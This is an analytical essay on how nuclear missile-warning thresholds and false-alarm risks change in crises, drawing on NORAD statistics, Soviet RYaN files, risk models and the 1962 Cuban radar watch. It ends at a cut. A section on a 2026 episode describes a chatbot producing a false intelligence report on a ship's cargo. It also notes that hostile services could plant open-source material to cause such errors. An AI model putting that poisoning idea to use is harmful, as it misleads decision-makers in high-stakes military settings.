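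Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet and then the Russian posture as warning systems improved, according to the National Security Archive. Russia's declared doctrine has since moved closer to Blair's reading. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it added massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these declarations may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, since Moscow's reasons for waiting for detonations have not changed. The Soviet record is fragmentary, and Podvig relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

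The known Soviet false alarms fit Podvig's account. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the combat computer to impress a visiting party official. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody activated the launch procedure. But none of the known alarms happened at the height of a crisis like that of 1962, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would have done in one.

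### Two standards in one American instruction

In 2011 US Strategic Command issued Instruction 534-16 on how crews report missile launches and nuclear detonations. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes, cautions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (July 2026) that the command may have since replaced the instruction.

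The instruction sets different standards for different missiles. Warning of an attack on North America must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error". For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in one region, known as theatre missiles, commanders have adopted "assured" warning. They want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false, because the missiles arrive too soon for careful checking. This is consistent with the threshold formula, because theatre warning mainly tells people to take cover, so a false alarm does little harm while a missed attack can kill many people.

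Strategic Command's staff described the trade-off between detecting real events and avoiding spurious reports as "adjustable", and added that spurious reports can never be eliminated. Their terms for theatre crews' errors show that they feared missed launches more than false alarms. A crew that fails to report a real launch has committed a "mission failure", while one that reports a launch that never happened has made a "false report", which it must cancel at once.

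One rule depends directly on the level of tension. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a theatre missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may let operators send it with one. This saves perhaps a second or two and leaves the required evidence unchanged, but it removes a safeguard against accidental reports when crews are most likely to be tired and hurried.

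Hayes is more concerned about how a false theatre report might spread. Theatre warning has its own reporting network, but it shares satellites and ground stations with the system that warns of attack on North America. A theatre report goes to forces in the region and, at the same time, to the Missile Warning Center, which checks it. During the Cold War, experts took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which might have kept an error in one region from spreading. Hayes thinks the present, more centralised system could spread and amplify such an error within minutes.

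Hayes infers this from the structure of the system and cites no case in which it happened. The inference is still plausible for a crisis, because a confrontation between nuclear-armed states could easily involve conventional missiles in one region. Theatre crews would then send many fast reports, some of them false, to the centre that also watches for an attack on North America. In an uneventful shift, crews at the Colorado base that runs the satellites detect between six and 20 missiles. In recent wars, the warring sides have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

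### The alarms of 1977 to 1983

Whether crisis rules are dangerous depends partly on how many alarms there are for them to act on. NORAD gave Marsh these yearly counts.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
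| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

A 30-day crisis would have included three or four conferences on a possible threat at the 1977 rate and about 21 at the 1983 rate. Threat assessment conferences were rarer, and at their average rate the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 7 per cent.

The zeros after 1980 partly result from a rule change. By 1985, Marsh wrote, if the sensor site could not confirm the launch, the NORAD commander would probably stop the process and look for a fault at headquarters. Before the change, the same display could lead to a threat assessment conference. NORAD had in effect raised this threshold in peacetime, after a run of embarrassing alarms.

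Three alarms from 1979 and 1980 show what the crisis rules might have done. The first, which is the least famous and perhaps the most worrying, came on 3 October 1979. According to the National Security Archive, radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, which led to a threat assessment conference. This appears to be the alarm that woke William Odom at the White House. In the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the Pentagon's command centre tells Odom that a missile has been launched off the Oregon coast, and he wonders how to use the four or five minutes left.

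Marsh believed that the sensor sites had detected nothing in all six threat assessment conferences. The Mount Hebo alarm does not fit this account, because the error came from the radar. A call to the site would not have exposed the error straight away, since the site's screen also showed a missile. In calm times, the lack of a satellite detection counted against the alarm. In a crisis, under the rule Blair described, the radar and the intelligence would have counted as two positive indications out of three, and NORAD could have reported high confidence to the president with only a few minutes left.

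The alarm of 9 November 1979, when a training tape filled NORAD's screens with Soviet missiles, looked much worse. Alarms sounded at other command posts too (UPI, 2019), but the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Crisis rules would have made less difference here than at Mount Hebo, provided the crew telephoned the sensor sites, because intelligence would have been the only positive source. A crew that mistook the screen display for a sensor report would have counted two positive sources.

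The third alarm came on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip put false missiles on the screens. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, the count jumped from two to zero to 200, which helped operators recognise the mistake. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information again. This time the staff kept it below the level of a threat assessment conference, as the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports, although some bomber crews still started their engines. The staff responded at a lower level because they now had a better explanation for the information.

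Time quotes a 1980 memo in which Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time, but ruled out any irretrievable action on "ambiguous computer information". That assurance depends on the rule for what counts as ambiguous. In October 1979, a report of one missile from one radar counted as ambiguous, but it would not have under the crisis rule.

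### Turning alarms into a probability of war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch to estimate how dangerous false alarms would be in a crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they estimated that an alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

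If a 30-day crisis brings 21 conferences on a possible threat, as the 1983 figure implies, only about one in 31 of them needs to stay unresolved for too long to create a 50 per cent chance of disaster. This estimate assumes that leaders would treat an unresolved alarm as an attack and act on it.

American records only partly support the models' assumption that leaders would switch to launch on warning in a crisis. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, so the capability was real. But President Reagan's directive on the subject, posted by the National Security Archive, stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, while leaving Soviet planners unsure how it would respond. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". The Joint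 Chiefs of Staff also defined launch on warning and launch under attack identically, so they may not have seen any switch to make.

The switch could still have happened without anyone choosing it. By Marsh's definitions, a president who waits for high confidence is following launch under attack, because high confidence requires two kinds of sensor. If NORAD gave high confidence based on one sensor in a crisis, a president following the same policy would be launching on warning.

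Barrett and colleagues' model includes the switch from two kinds of sensor to one. For crises, they also counted a possible-threat conference as a serious alarm if it was still unresolved when the time to decide ran out. They did this partly because Blair reported that NORAD treated sensor outages as signs of attack. The share of alarms still unresolved at that point is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available to decide and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. The table applies the formula to their most likely decision times.

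| Apparent attack | Sensors required | US time to decide | Left unresolved | Russian time to decide | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Two | 15 min | 1.3% | 11 min | 4% |
| Land-based missile | One | 20 min | 0.3% | 16 min | 1% |
| Submarine missile | Two | none | 100% | none | 100% |
| Submarine missile | One | 3 min | 40% | none | 100% |

Requiring less evidence for an alarm gives leaders more time, so fewer alarms run past the deadline, but it also means an error in a single sensor is enough to trigger one. For a submarine launch, the lower threshold gives American leaders about three more minutes and Russian leaders no extra time.

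The model's other inputs have weaker support. The annual chance of a crisis ranges from zero to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value. The alarm rates are the American ones in Marsh's table, applied to both countries. Barrett and colleagues found no applicable case for estimating the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false warning in a crisis decides to launch, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which means that leaders in the model launch half the time on average.

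The median annual risks are 0.9 per cent overall and 0.3 per cent from crises alone, lower than the means of 2 and 1 per cent given earlier, because a few combinations of inputs produce very high risks. The 90 per cent range for crises alone is 0.001 to 5 per cent. Dividing the 1 per cent mean by the average crisis rate, about 2.7 per cent a year, gives roughly one chance in three that a crisis ends in inadvertent war. This is close to Wallace and colleagues' estimate of 50 per cent, but it is only weak support for that estimate, because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times from the earlier model and used the same NORAD data.

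An average modelled crisis, lasting about three weeks, would bring about 17 possible-threat conferences in the two countries combined, but only about 0.1 threat assessment conferences. If half of the alarms looked like submarine attacks, about six of the 17 would stay unresolved. Nearly all of the serious alarms in a modelled crisis are therefore possible-threat conferences that ran out of time, and they add to the crisis risk only because an unresolved alarm is assumed to count as evidence of attack.

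About four of those six are on the Russian side, where the model allows no time to resolve a submarine alarm. If Podvig is right that Moscow would have waited for detonations, these four could not have led to war in this way. That would remove about two thirds of the serious crisis alarms for the Soviet period. Whether it would also remove them for Russia today depends on how literally one reads the 2020 and 2024 doctrines.

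The calm estimate is weak for a different reason. Barrett and colleagues based the chance that a leader launches in calm times on one case, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in January 1995. They assumed that President Yeltsin considered a response and decided against it. With one restraint in one trial, their method gives an average launch probability of one third. Podvig doubts that the leaders' emergency terminals were active that day and notes evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Removing the case raises the average to one half, so the modelled risk of war is higher if the near miss never happened. Similarly, halving the rate of false alarms in the model cuts the risk by less than half, because each past alarm that came to nothing counts as evidence that such alarms are usually harmless.

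Barrett and colleagues checked their result against history and found that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a mean risk above 8 per cent a year. The check is even weaker for crises, because their model describes systems in place since about 1975 and the one crisis they count as certain was in 1962, so no crisis of that kind has tested the rules the model describes.

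The more useful result may be the comparison between remedies. Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk if both countries kept their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that a submarine-launched missile would take as long to arrive as a land-based one, and if each side believed the other was doing so. The median risk in the crisis-only version fell from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent a year, with no change in the number of false alarms or in the evidence required. The obstacle is verifying where the submarines are, which they left to later work.

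## Estimating the chance of attack from political tension

NORAD's crisis formula changed with tension because officers judged that intelligence pointed to an attack. Software that adjusts an alert threshold would need that judgement as a number, and the threshold would depend heavily on it. In the earlier worked example, the only reason to lower the cutoff was that the prior probability of attack rose from one in a million per day to one in a thousand.

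### From political signs to a probability

The usual method is Bayesian updating, which applies the odds rule from the smoke alarm example again with each new sign. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck applied it to the American nuclear command system in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened.

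Suppose the odds of attack on a given day start at one in a million. Within a week, a rival issues an ultimatum, sends an unusual number of submarines to sea and moves officials' families out of the capital. If each sign is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, the odds rise a thousandfold, to the crisis figure of one in a thousand. Multiplying this way is valid only if the signs are independent. If all three belong to one planned show of resolve, the second and third add little, and a better estimate might be one in 50,000.

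Blum and Paté-Cornell's model handles this better than a simple tally does. The analyst starts with the slow-changing drivers of a crisis, such as the adversary's intentions and capabilities. The model represents the crisis as a chain of states, with a probability of passing from each state to the next. Each incoming report updates the probabilities of which state the crisis is in, by an amount that depends on the credibility of its source. The model then projects when an attack might come. The analyst must supply the starting probabilities and restart the model if one of the slow-changing drivers changes. Blum and Paté-Cornell expect such changes to be rare when the model is used for tactical warning. Strategic warning covers longer periods, in which a new leader or a new war aim is often what the analyst is trying to assess.

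The prior probability of attack depends mostly on beliefs about the adversary's intentions. As the Cold War ended, Western governments stopped expecting a Soviet invasion of Western Europe while the armies facing them were still in place. Blair and Steinbruner (1991), in *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, took this as a reminder that security is as much a state of mind as a physical condition. An estimate based on tank counts would have stayed too high. They also pointed out that the safety standards engineers apply to rare disasters, such as a reactor meltdown, had been extended to nuclear forces in peacetime but not in an advanced crisis. A tension estimate would matter most in such a crisis.

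### A number with no track record

No state with a missile warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so estimates of the chance of one can't be checked against outcomes, as rain forecasts can. About 65 years without an attack rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only risks above roughly 4.5 per cent a year, or one in 8,000 per day. A daily risk of one in a million fits the record about as well as one in a billion.

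The historical record is almost useless for estimating the daily chance of attack during a crisis. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis passed without an attack, which rules out only a daily chance above about 21 per cent. *The Influence of Atmospherics on Nuclear Deterrence*, a student paper by Koltas that US Strategic Command has posted, lists eight crises, from Suez in 1956 to the Indian-Pakistani standoff of 2001–02. Even if each lasted 30 days, together they would lower the limit only to about 1.2 per cent a day, which is still 12 times the worked example's crisis prior of one in a thousand. Showing that this prior was too high would take about 3,000 crisis days without an attack, or about 7,000 years at one three-week crisis every 50 years.

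If no attack follows a high estimate of risk, that is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because the precautions it prompted may have deterred the attack. Each likelihood ratio compares how often a warning sign appears before an attack with how often it appears when no attack is coming. Historians can count how often a rival has mobilised, held exercises or evacuated people without attacking. How often these things come before a nuclear attack can only be guessed, usually from older wars.

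Koltas's scoring shows how arbitrary a home-made index can be. It gives a leader's surroundings +1 or −1 on each of up to 11 yes-or-no questions, so a growing economy carries as much weight as a rival's hostile intent. Khrushchev's total for Suez is +3, partly because perceived hostile intent is scored +1, although the paper's key gives it −1. Correcting this lowers the total to +1. Koltas was studying how leaders respond to threats and did not propose the index for warning, but anyone building a tension score would also have to choose what to include and how to weight it, with no outcomes to check those choices against.

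### What RYaN counted

The Soviet Union tried this on a large scale with RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a programme to detect preparations for a Western first strike. In late 1980 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told officers that the party had warned them not to "overlook the possibility of a US missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched the programme in May 1981, and the National Security Archive (2018) has posted his speeches to KGB officers from that year. The instruction was to allow no surprises, which in terms of the threshold formula set the loss from a miss very high and left out the loss from a false alarm.

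*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains the East German files on the programme, with commentary. In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London office seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Officers were to find likely evacuation sites, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) expanded the list to 292 signs, covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. They ranged from the White House car park to the handling of the most important papers at the US National Archives.

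Some of the signs were sensible. The watchers had noticed two aircraft equipped to keep a president in command during a nuclear war, and any sudden use of them would have been worth knowing about. Other signs, such as the mass slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of oil, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared. Schaefer and colleagues suspect that this template came from Hitler's surprise invasion of 1941. But a third of American strategic forces were on permanent alert and could have fired without any of these preparations. Such signs were therefore unlikely to appear even before a real attack, which is a serious defect in a warning indicator.

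The monthly reports continued until April 1989. In its report for September 1986, the KGB listed an FBI database of fingerprints of people who worked with nuclear material. For October, it reported tighter policing in seven countries and attributed this to the threat of terrorism.

### The computer's reading

The KGB also had a computer model, which went on line in 1979. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes it from intelligence that the United States kept secret until 2015. About 200 staff supplied the model's data. It held 40,000 weighted items, chosen for the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model rated the Soviet Union's combined power against that of the United States, which it set at 100. The experts thought a rating of 70 was comfortable,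 60 safe and 40 critical. By 1984 the rating was 45, and the Politburo was receiving monthly reports from the model.

This rating measured relative strength. It served as a warning only on the assumption that Washington would be tempted to strike once it was far enough ahead, which nobody could test. Weakness also raises M, the added loss from a miss. The advisory board thought an accurate model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. A leader who takes that result as evidence of a higher chance of attack, and then also treats the same vulnerability as a reason to act early, counts it twice.

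The readings' influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The board found no military plans tied to the model. One partly redacted sentence refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40, but the redaction hides whose view this was. Most of the Politburo had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that such leaders would have trusted a figure from a computer. A CIA article on the period argues that they wanted RYaN's data in order to strike first. However, Andropov told the East German security minister in May 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, adding "Maybe I am wrong." Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, later called the programme a sort of window dressing. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, concludes from the East German files that RYaN probably did not have the central role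 in the crisis of November 1983 that historians have given it. It may be safest to conclude that RYaN reinforced a fear the leaders already had.

There is stronger evidence that collection requirements biased the readings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was also a British agent, recalled that officers had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. These reports alarmed officials in Moscow, who asked for more. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, thought the exercise was a waste of time but carried it out anyway.

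A requirement to report only alarming signs can make a reassuring month look frightening, even if no officer lies. East Germany's foreign intelligence service said it could cover 226 of the 292 signs. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month and is one and a half times as likely to appear before an attack. About 11 signs will then appear in an ordinary month. An analyst who sees only those 11 and multiplies their ratios will conclude that the odds of attack have risen almost ninetyfold. But the other 215 signs did not appear, and each absence is slight evidence against an attack. When the analyst counts those too, the odds end up about 70 per cent lower than they started.

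### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which draws on four anonymous sources, reports that forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials investigated the report's origin and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

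The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked the chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret intercepts and reached the wrong answer. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

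A tension estimate would rely on the kind of intelligence report described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an Intercept commentary by Biddle (2026). A program that lowered its alert threshold when a rival seemed to be moving nuclear components in a war zone would have lowered it that day. An actual boarding would have given China a real reason to raise its own estimate. Biddle argues that the episode could have led to human extinction, but that would have required a long chain of further mistakes. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source, and no missile warning system was involved.

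Base rates make such errors likely. If one ship in 10,000 carried weapons components, and a chatbot misidentified one in 100 innocent cargoes this way, about 99 of every 100 such reports would be false. Officials caught the error by asking where the report came from, much as calls to the sensor sites exposed the false displays at NORAD. They apparently had enough time to ask. Leaders facing a missile warning might not, and by then the bad report could already be part of their prior estimate of the chance of attack, several steps removed from its source. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise argues that AI outside the nuclear command system can give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their decisions.

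### Evidence counted twice

Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of separate pieces of evidence, so counting one piece twice distorts the result more than it would in an average. For example, if the prior chance of attack in a crisis is one in a thousand, and a radar track is 30 times as probable in an attack as otherwise, the track raises the chance of attack to about 3 per cent. If the same track had already gone into an intelligence summary that raised the tension estimate before the warning system evaluated it, the factor of 30 would be applied twice and the estimate would be 47 per cent.

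A commander who adjusts for tension when the cutoff has already been adjusted for it makes the same mistake. In the worked example, multiplying the odds by a thousand a second time would raise the estimated chance of attack from 50 to 99.9 per cent without any new evidence.

Blum and Paté-Cornell's model guards against this. Evidence about intentions can affect the forecast only through one set of variables, and reports from the same source share one credibility rating, so several reports from an unreliable source count for little. This works if the analyst knows where each report came from. Once a chatbot has combined intercepts and open-source material into a single finding, a later reader cannot easily tell that two reports share a source. Any scheme that shifts a threshold with tension therefore needs a list of the evidence used in the prior, which the warning crew can see.

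### Tension raised on purpose

An adversary that cannot fake a missile launch may still be able to fake a crisis with menacing speeches, an exercise or a planted rumour. If the alert threshold falls as tension rises, these acts can multiply the other side's false alarms. The adversary might want to wear out crews, provoke an embarrassing alert, or learn how the other side responds. A third state that would benefit from a clash between the two also has a motive. On this point a fixed threshold is better, because nobody can move it by acting threatening.

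The RYaN records come close to demonstrating this. Gordievsky had the KGB's instructions, so British intelligence could learn which signs Moscow was looking for. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quotes the FBI as saying that American agencies had used some double-agent operations to give the other side material that it could read as implying plans for a pre-emptive attack. Nothing suggests that the agencies meant to frighten Moscow. The board complained that nobody had connected these operations with the warning indicators. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told Wolf of "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators.

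Chatbots make it easier to plant false information. The chatbot in the ship episode drew partly on open sources, and anyone with a website can add to those. CNN reported the episode as an honest error, but a hostile intelligence service could try to cause the same error deliberately.

Designers can limit the damage by giving most weight to signs that take a lot of effort to fake. Sending most of a submarine fleet to sea takes up crew and maintenance time, whereas an angry editorial takes little effort to publish. A sign that a rival can display whenever it likes has a likelihood ratio near one. Signs that take a lot of effort can still mislead, since a state that wants to look dangerous may make that effort.

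A state planning a surprise attack has good reason to look calm, and doing so helps it more if the warning system demands stronger evidence in calm times. Until the late 1970s, Soviet planners expected nuclear war to develop in stages from a political crisis, and most of their forces needed days to reach full readiness. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that before the early 1980s the Soviet warning system could probably have given little notice of an attack that came without a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that expecting a slow build-up has made American warning similarly complacent, including in how operators are trained.

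### Slow to come down

Days without an attack are weak evidence that a crisis has passed. If the daily chance of attack is one in a thousand when the danger is real, a month without an attack lowers the odds of danger by only about 3 per cent, because such a month is likely either way. The estimate falls substantially only if the signs of tension reverse or somebody decides that the crisis is over.

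RYaN had no such person. Its new division dates from July 1984, and East Germany began collecting in earnest in 1985, after the worst of the tension. The KGB's report for September 1987 listed the planned elimination of a whole class of NATO missiles under a heading about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack. The services also interpreted new facts to fit what they already believed. The Nuclear Museum quotes Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, recalling that President Reagan's missile defence plan of 1983 "jibed beautifully with the RYAN concept". KGB and East German agents inside NATO headquarters could see that the alliance's crisis procedures were there to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack, but their services decided that NATO could also use them to launch an attack.

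A program could halve its estimate every week after the last bad sign, which would reverse the thousandfold rise in ten weeks. Even if all 70 days counted as false crisis days, there would be a little over three for each day of a three-week crisis, well under the limit of about twelve calculated earlier. Halving the estimate every month would take ten months and exceed the limit. A slow decline is therefore tolerable if it takes weeks, but much less so if it takes as long as RYaN's did.

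People also hold on to low estimates. American analysts wrote in 1984 that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. According to the board, they defended this view by explaining away facts that did not fit it. The board called this perseveration, a British term for early judgements continuing to shape later ones after the evidence has changed.

### What a fixed prior discards

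Political context is still useful. A system that ignores it treats the same warning data the same way in calm and in crisis, which is a large error if the danger has changed. The 1984 estimates discarded this context. The board wrote that if Soviet leaders did fear an attack and Washington acted as though they did not, provocative exercises could have unintentionally raised the risk of war.

The board proposed that analysts replace their single best answer with a few complete explanations of the evidence. They would give each explanation rough odds, such as "two to one", and say how much the country stood to lose by wrongly rejecting it. This would keep the probability and the loss in the threshold formula separate. Suppose an analyst in 1984 had thought there was only a one in five chance that Soviet fear was genuine, but that wrongly dismissing that explanation would do ten times as much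 harm as wrongly dismissing the alternative. Genuine fear would still have carried more than twice the weight of the alternative.

The evidence can probably support only rough odds. In the worked example, a tenfold error in the prior moves the cutoff by about 0.4 standard deviations, a third of the distance between calm and crisis. That is accurate enough to tell a real crisis from an ordinary month, but a threshold that changed with each day's news would mostly reflect errors in the estimate. Two or three settings would keep most of the information. If an officer had to give reasons for the chosen setting and renew them every week or so, the estimate would come down again when the reasons ran out. This would be little protection against a rival who kept giving the officer reasons to stay at a high setting.

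## Why sensors and classifiers make different errors in a crisis

Choosing a good cutoff for a crisis requires knowing how often the sensors err. The worked example lowered the cutoff from 5.30 to 4.15 on the assumption that a day without an attack looks the same on the sensors in a crisis as in calm periods. That assumption failed in October 1962, when the United States was watching Cuba with radars it had put into service only days before, and the crisis itself helped cause several false warnings.

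### The radar watch on Cuba

In 1962, the large American warning radars all faced north, towards the Soviet Union. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, it had no way to detect a launch from the south, so the Air Force assigned three other radars to the task under the code name Falling Leaves. Their crews expected to have at most five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact.

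The official reports written afterwards describe no serious false warning, and one of them recommended setting up the same system in any later superpower crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan checked them against site logbooks, unit histories and interviews for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which Kelly (2012) quotes at length in *Operation Falling Leaves*. Sagan found at least three false warnings, whereas an engineer using only the official reports would have put the crisis error rate at zero.

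The three radars were supposed to check one another, but they started work on different days. The radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, started on 24 October. The one at Laredo, Texas, started on the 28th, with poorly trained contract crews and no quick way to test the equipment. The one at Thomasville, Alabama, started before dawn on the 30th, after the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the missiles, according to McMullen, Volan and colleagues in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a history that the command's staff wrote soon afterwards. Sagan found that the Thomasville radar was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency because it lacked spare parts and maintenance instructions.

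On the afternoon of 26 October, a missile appeared on the Moorestown screens. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida, and nobody had arranged to tell the radar crews about such tests. The Pentagon had already postponed a rocket launch that would have passed over Cuba on the 24th, in case Soviet or Cuban forces took it for an attack. Laredo was not yet working, so the Moorestown crew had only its own radar. After a few minutes the track headed south-east, with no predicted impact in the United States, and the crew recognised the missile as friendly. A colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice, and American tests apparently caused no further alarms.

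Moorestown's next error was more serious. Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, its operators told NORAD that a nuclear attack was under way and that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, follows Sagan in listing two missing safeguards. The facility that normally sent out notice of passing satellites had other work during the crisis, and no overlapping radar was running to contradict the report. NORAD went on alert, 9:02 passed without an explosion, and Moorestown then reported the cause.

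At 5:26 that evening, the crew at Laredo, which had just started its shift, mistook another satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. Officers at NORAD trusted the report more because they thought it came from Moorestown, and Moorestown did not correct them. Again no impact followed, and by the time the warning reached NORAD's commander, it had little credibility left.

On the 26th, a few more minutes of tracking settled the question. On the 28th, it was settled when nothing exploded, and a government that planned to launch before impact could not have waited for that. Moorestown and Laredo falsely reported two attacks to NORAD within five days of the start of the watch, whereas Marsh counted about one serious false alarm a year at NORAD in the late 1970s. The comparison is rough because the equipment and the definitions differ. The rate was probably also falling by the end of the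 week, because the Air Force fixed the problem with test launches as soon as it appeared. But a crisis may end before the crews find the faults in a system built for it.

The rush also increased the risk of misses. The Air Defense Command added radar planes and picket ships around Florida to catch low-flying aircraft from Cuba. Reports from these planes and ships overloaded the communications lines, and some low-flying targets escaped detection. McMullen and colleagues call this a paradox because adding sensors was the greatest threat to the coverage.

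### Busier skies and noisier sensors

Permanent warning systems avoid some of these problems, but the activity they monitor still changes in a crisis. In recent wars, launches have risen from a handful in a quiet shift to hundreds in a day. If a system wrongly predicts an impact in North America for one launch in 100,000, it will produce one false attack warning about every 14 years at 20 launches a day. At 400 a day, it will produce one about every eight months, and a three-week crisis will have an 8 per cent chance of including one.

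The threshold formula accounts for the larger number of launches in a crisis if the system scores each launch separately. If there are 20 times as many launches but the daily chance of attack is the same, the prior probability that any given launch is an attack is a twentieth of what it was. In the worked example, this raises the best crisis cutoff from 4.15 to 4.65, which reverses more than two fifths of the reduction that tension justified.

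Exercises add real launches that look hostile. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles in a training exercise, and data from an American sensor suggested that one was heading for the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* lists this as one of the alarms that led to a threat assessment conference. The sensor was tracking a real object, as at Mount Hebo five months earlier.

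Ordinary activity can look threatening. One night during the Suez crisis of 1956, the American air-defence headquarters received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. According to Phillips, it later emerged that the aircraft over Turkey were a flight of swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

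When a state cancels its drills, every remaining alarm becomes more convincing because people can no longer explain it as practice. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that nobody would hold a practice alert at that level of readiness, so they believed that war had begun. Their reasoning was sound, but they didn't know about the faulty wiring. A call to Duluth exposed the error, and a car stopped the aircraft as they started down the runway.

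Dispersing aircraft is meant to protect them, but it puts them where an accident can look like an attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on airborne alert crashed seven miles from the American warning radar at Thule, Greenland. NORAD could check on Thule by radio, by a relay through that bomber, and by a sensor that detected nuclear explosions. Phillips points out that if the bomber's weapons had detonated, both radio links would have gone dead and the sensor would have shown an explosion. All three would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

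Jamming and breakdowns are also hard to tell apart. When infrared satellites were new, people mistook a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a laser attack on a satellite's sensor. In November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and the northern warning radars at the same moment, and bomber crews started their engines. The crew of a B-52 near Thule radioed the radar station and reported that nothing had happened. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado. An enemy has more reason to jam or cut such links in a crisis, so a lost connection is better evidence of attack then than in calm times, though nobody can measure how much better.

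Suppose that in the worked example this noise raises the standard deviation of scores on days without an attack from 1 to 1.5 in a crisis, while the distribution of scores for an attack stays the same. At the crisis cutoff of 4.15, false alarms then come about once a year instead of once in 165 years, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 98 to 26 per cent. The best cutoff for the noisier detector is 5.47, which misses 30 per cent of attacks. That is higher than the calm setting of 5.30, even though the prior probability of an attack has risen a thousandfold.

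The figure of one half is invented, but a system that tracks tension and not its own noise could clearly move the threshold in the wrong direction.

### Classifiers that have never seen an attack

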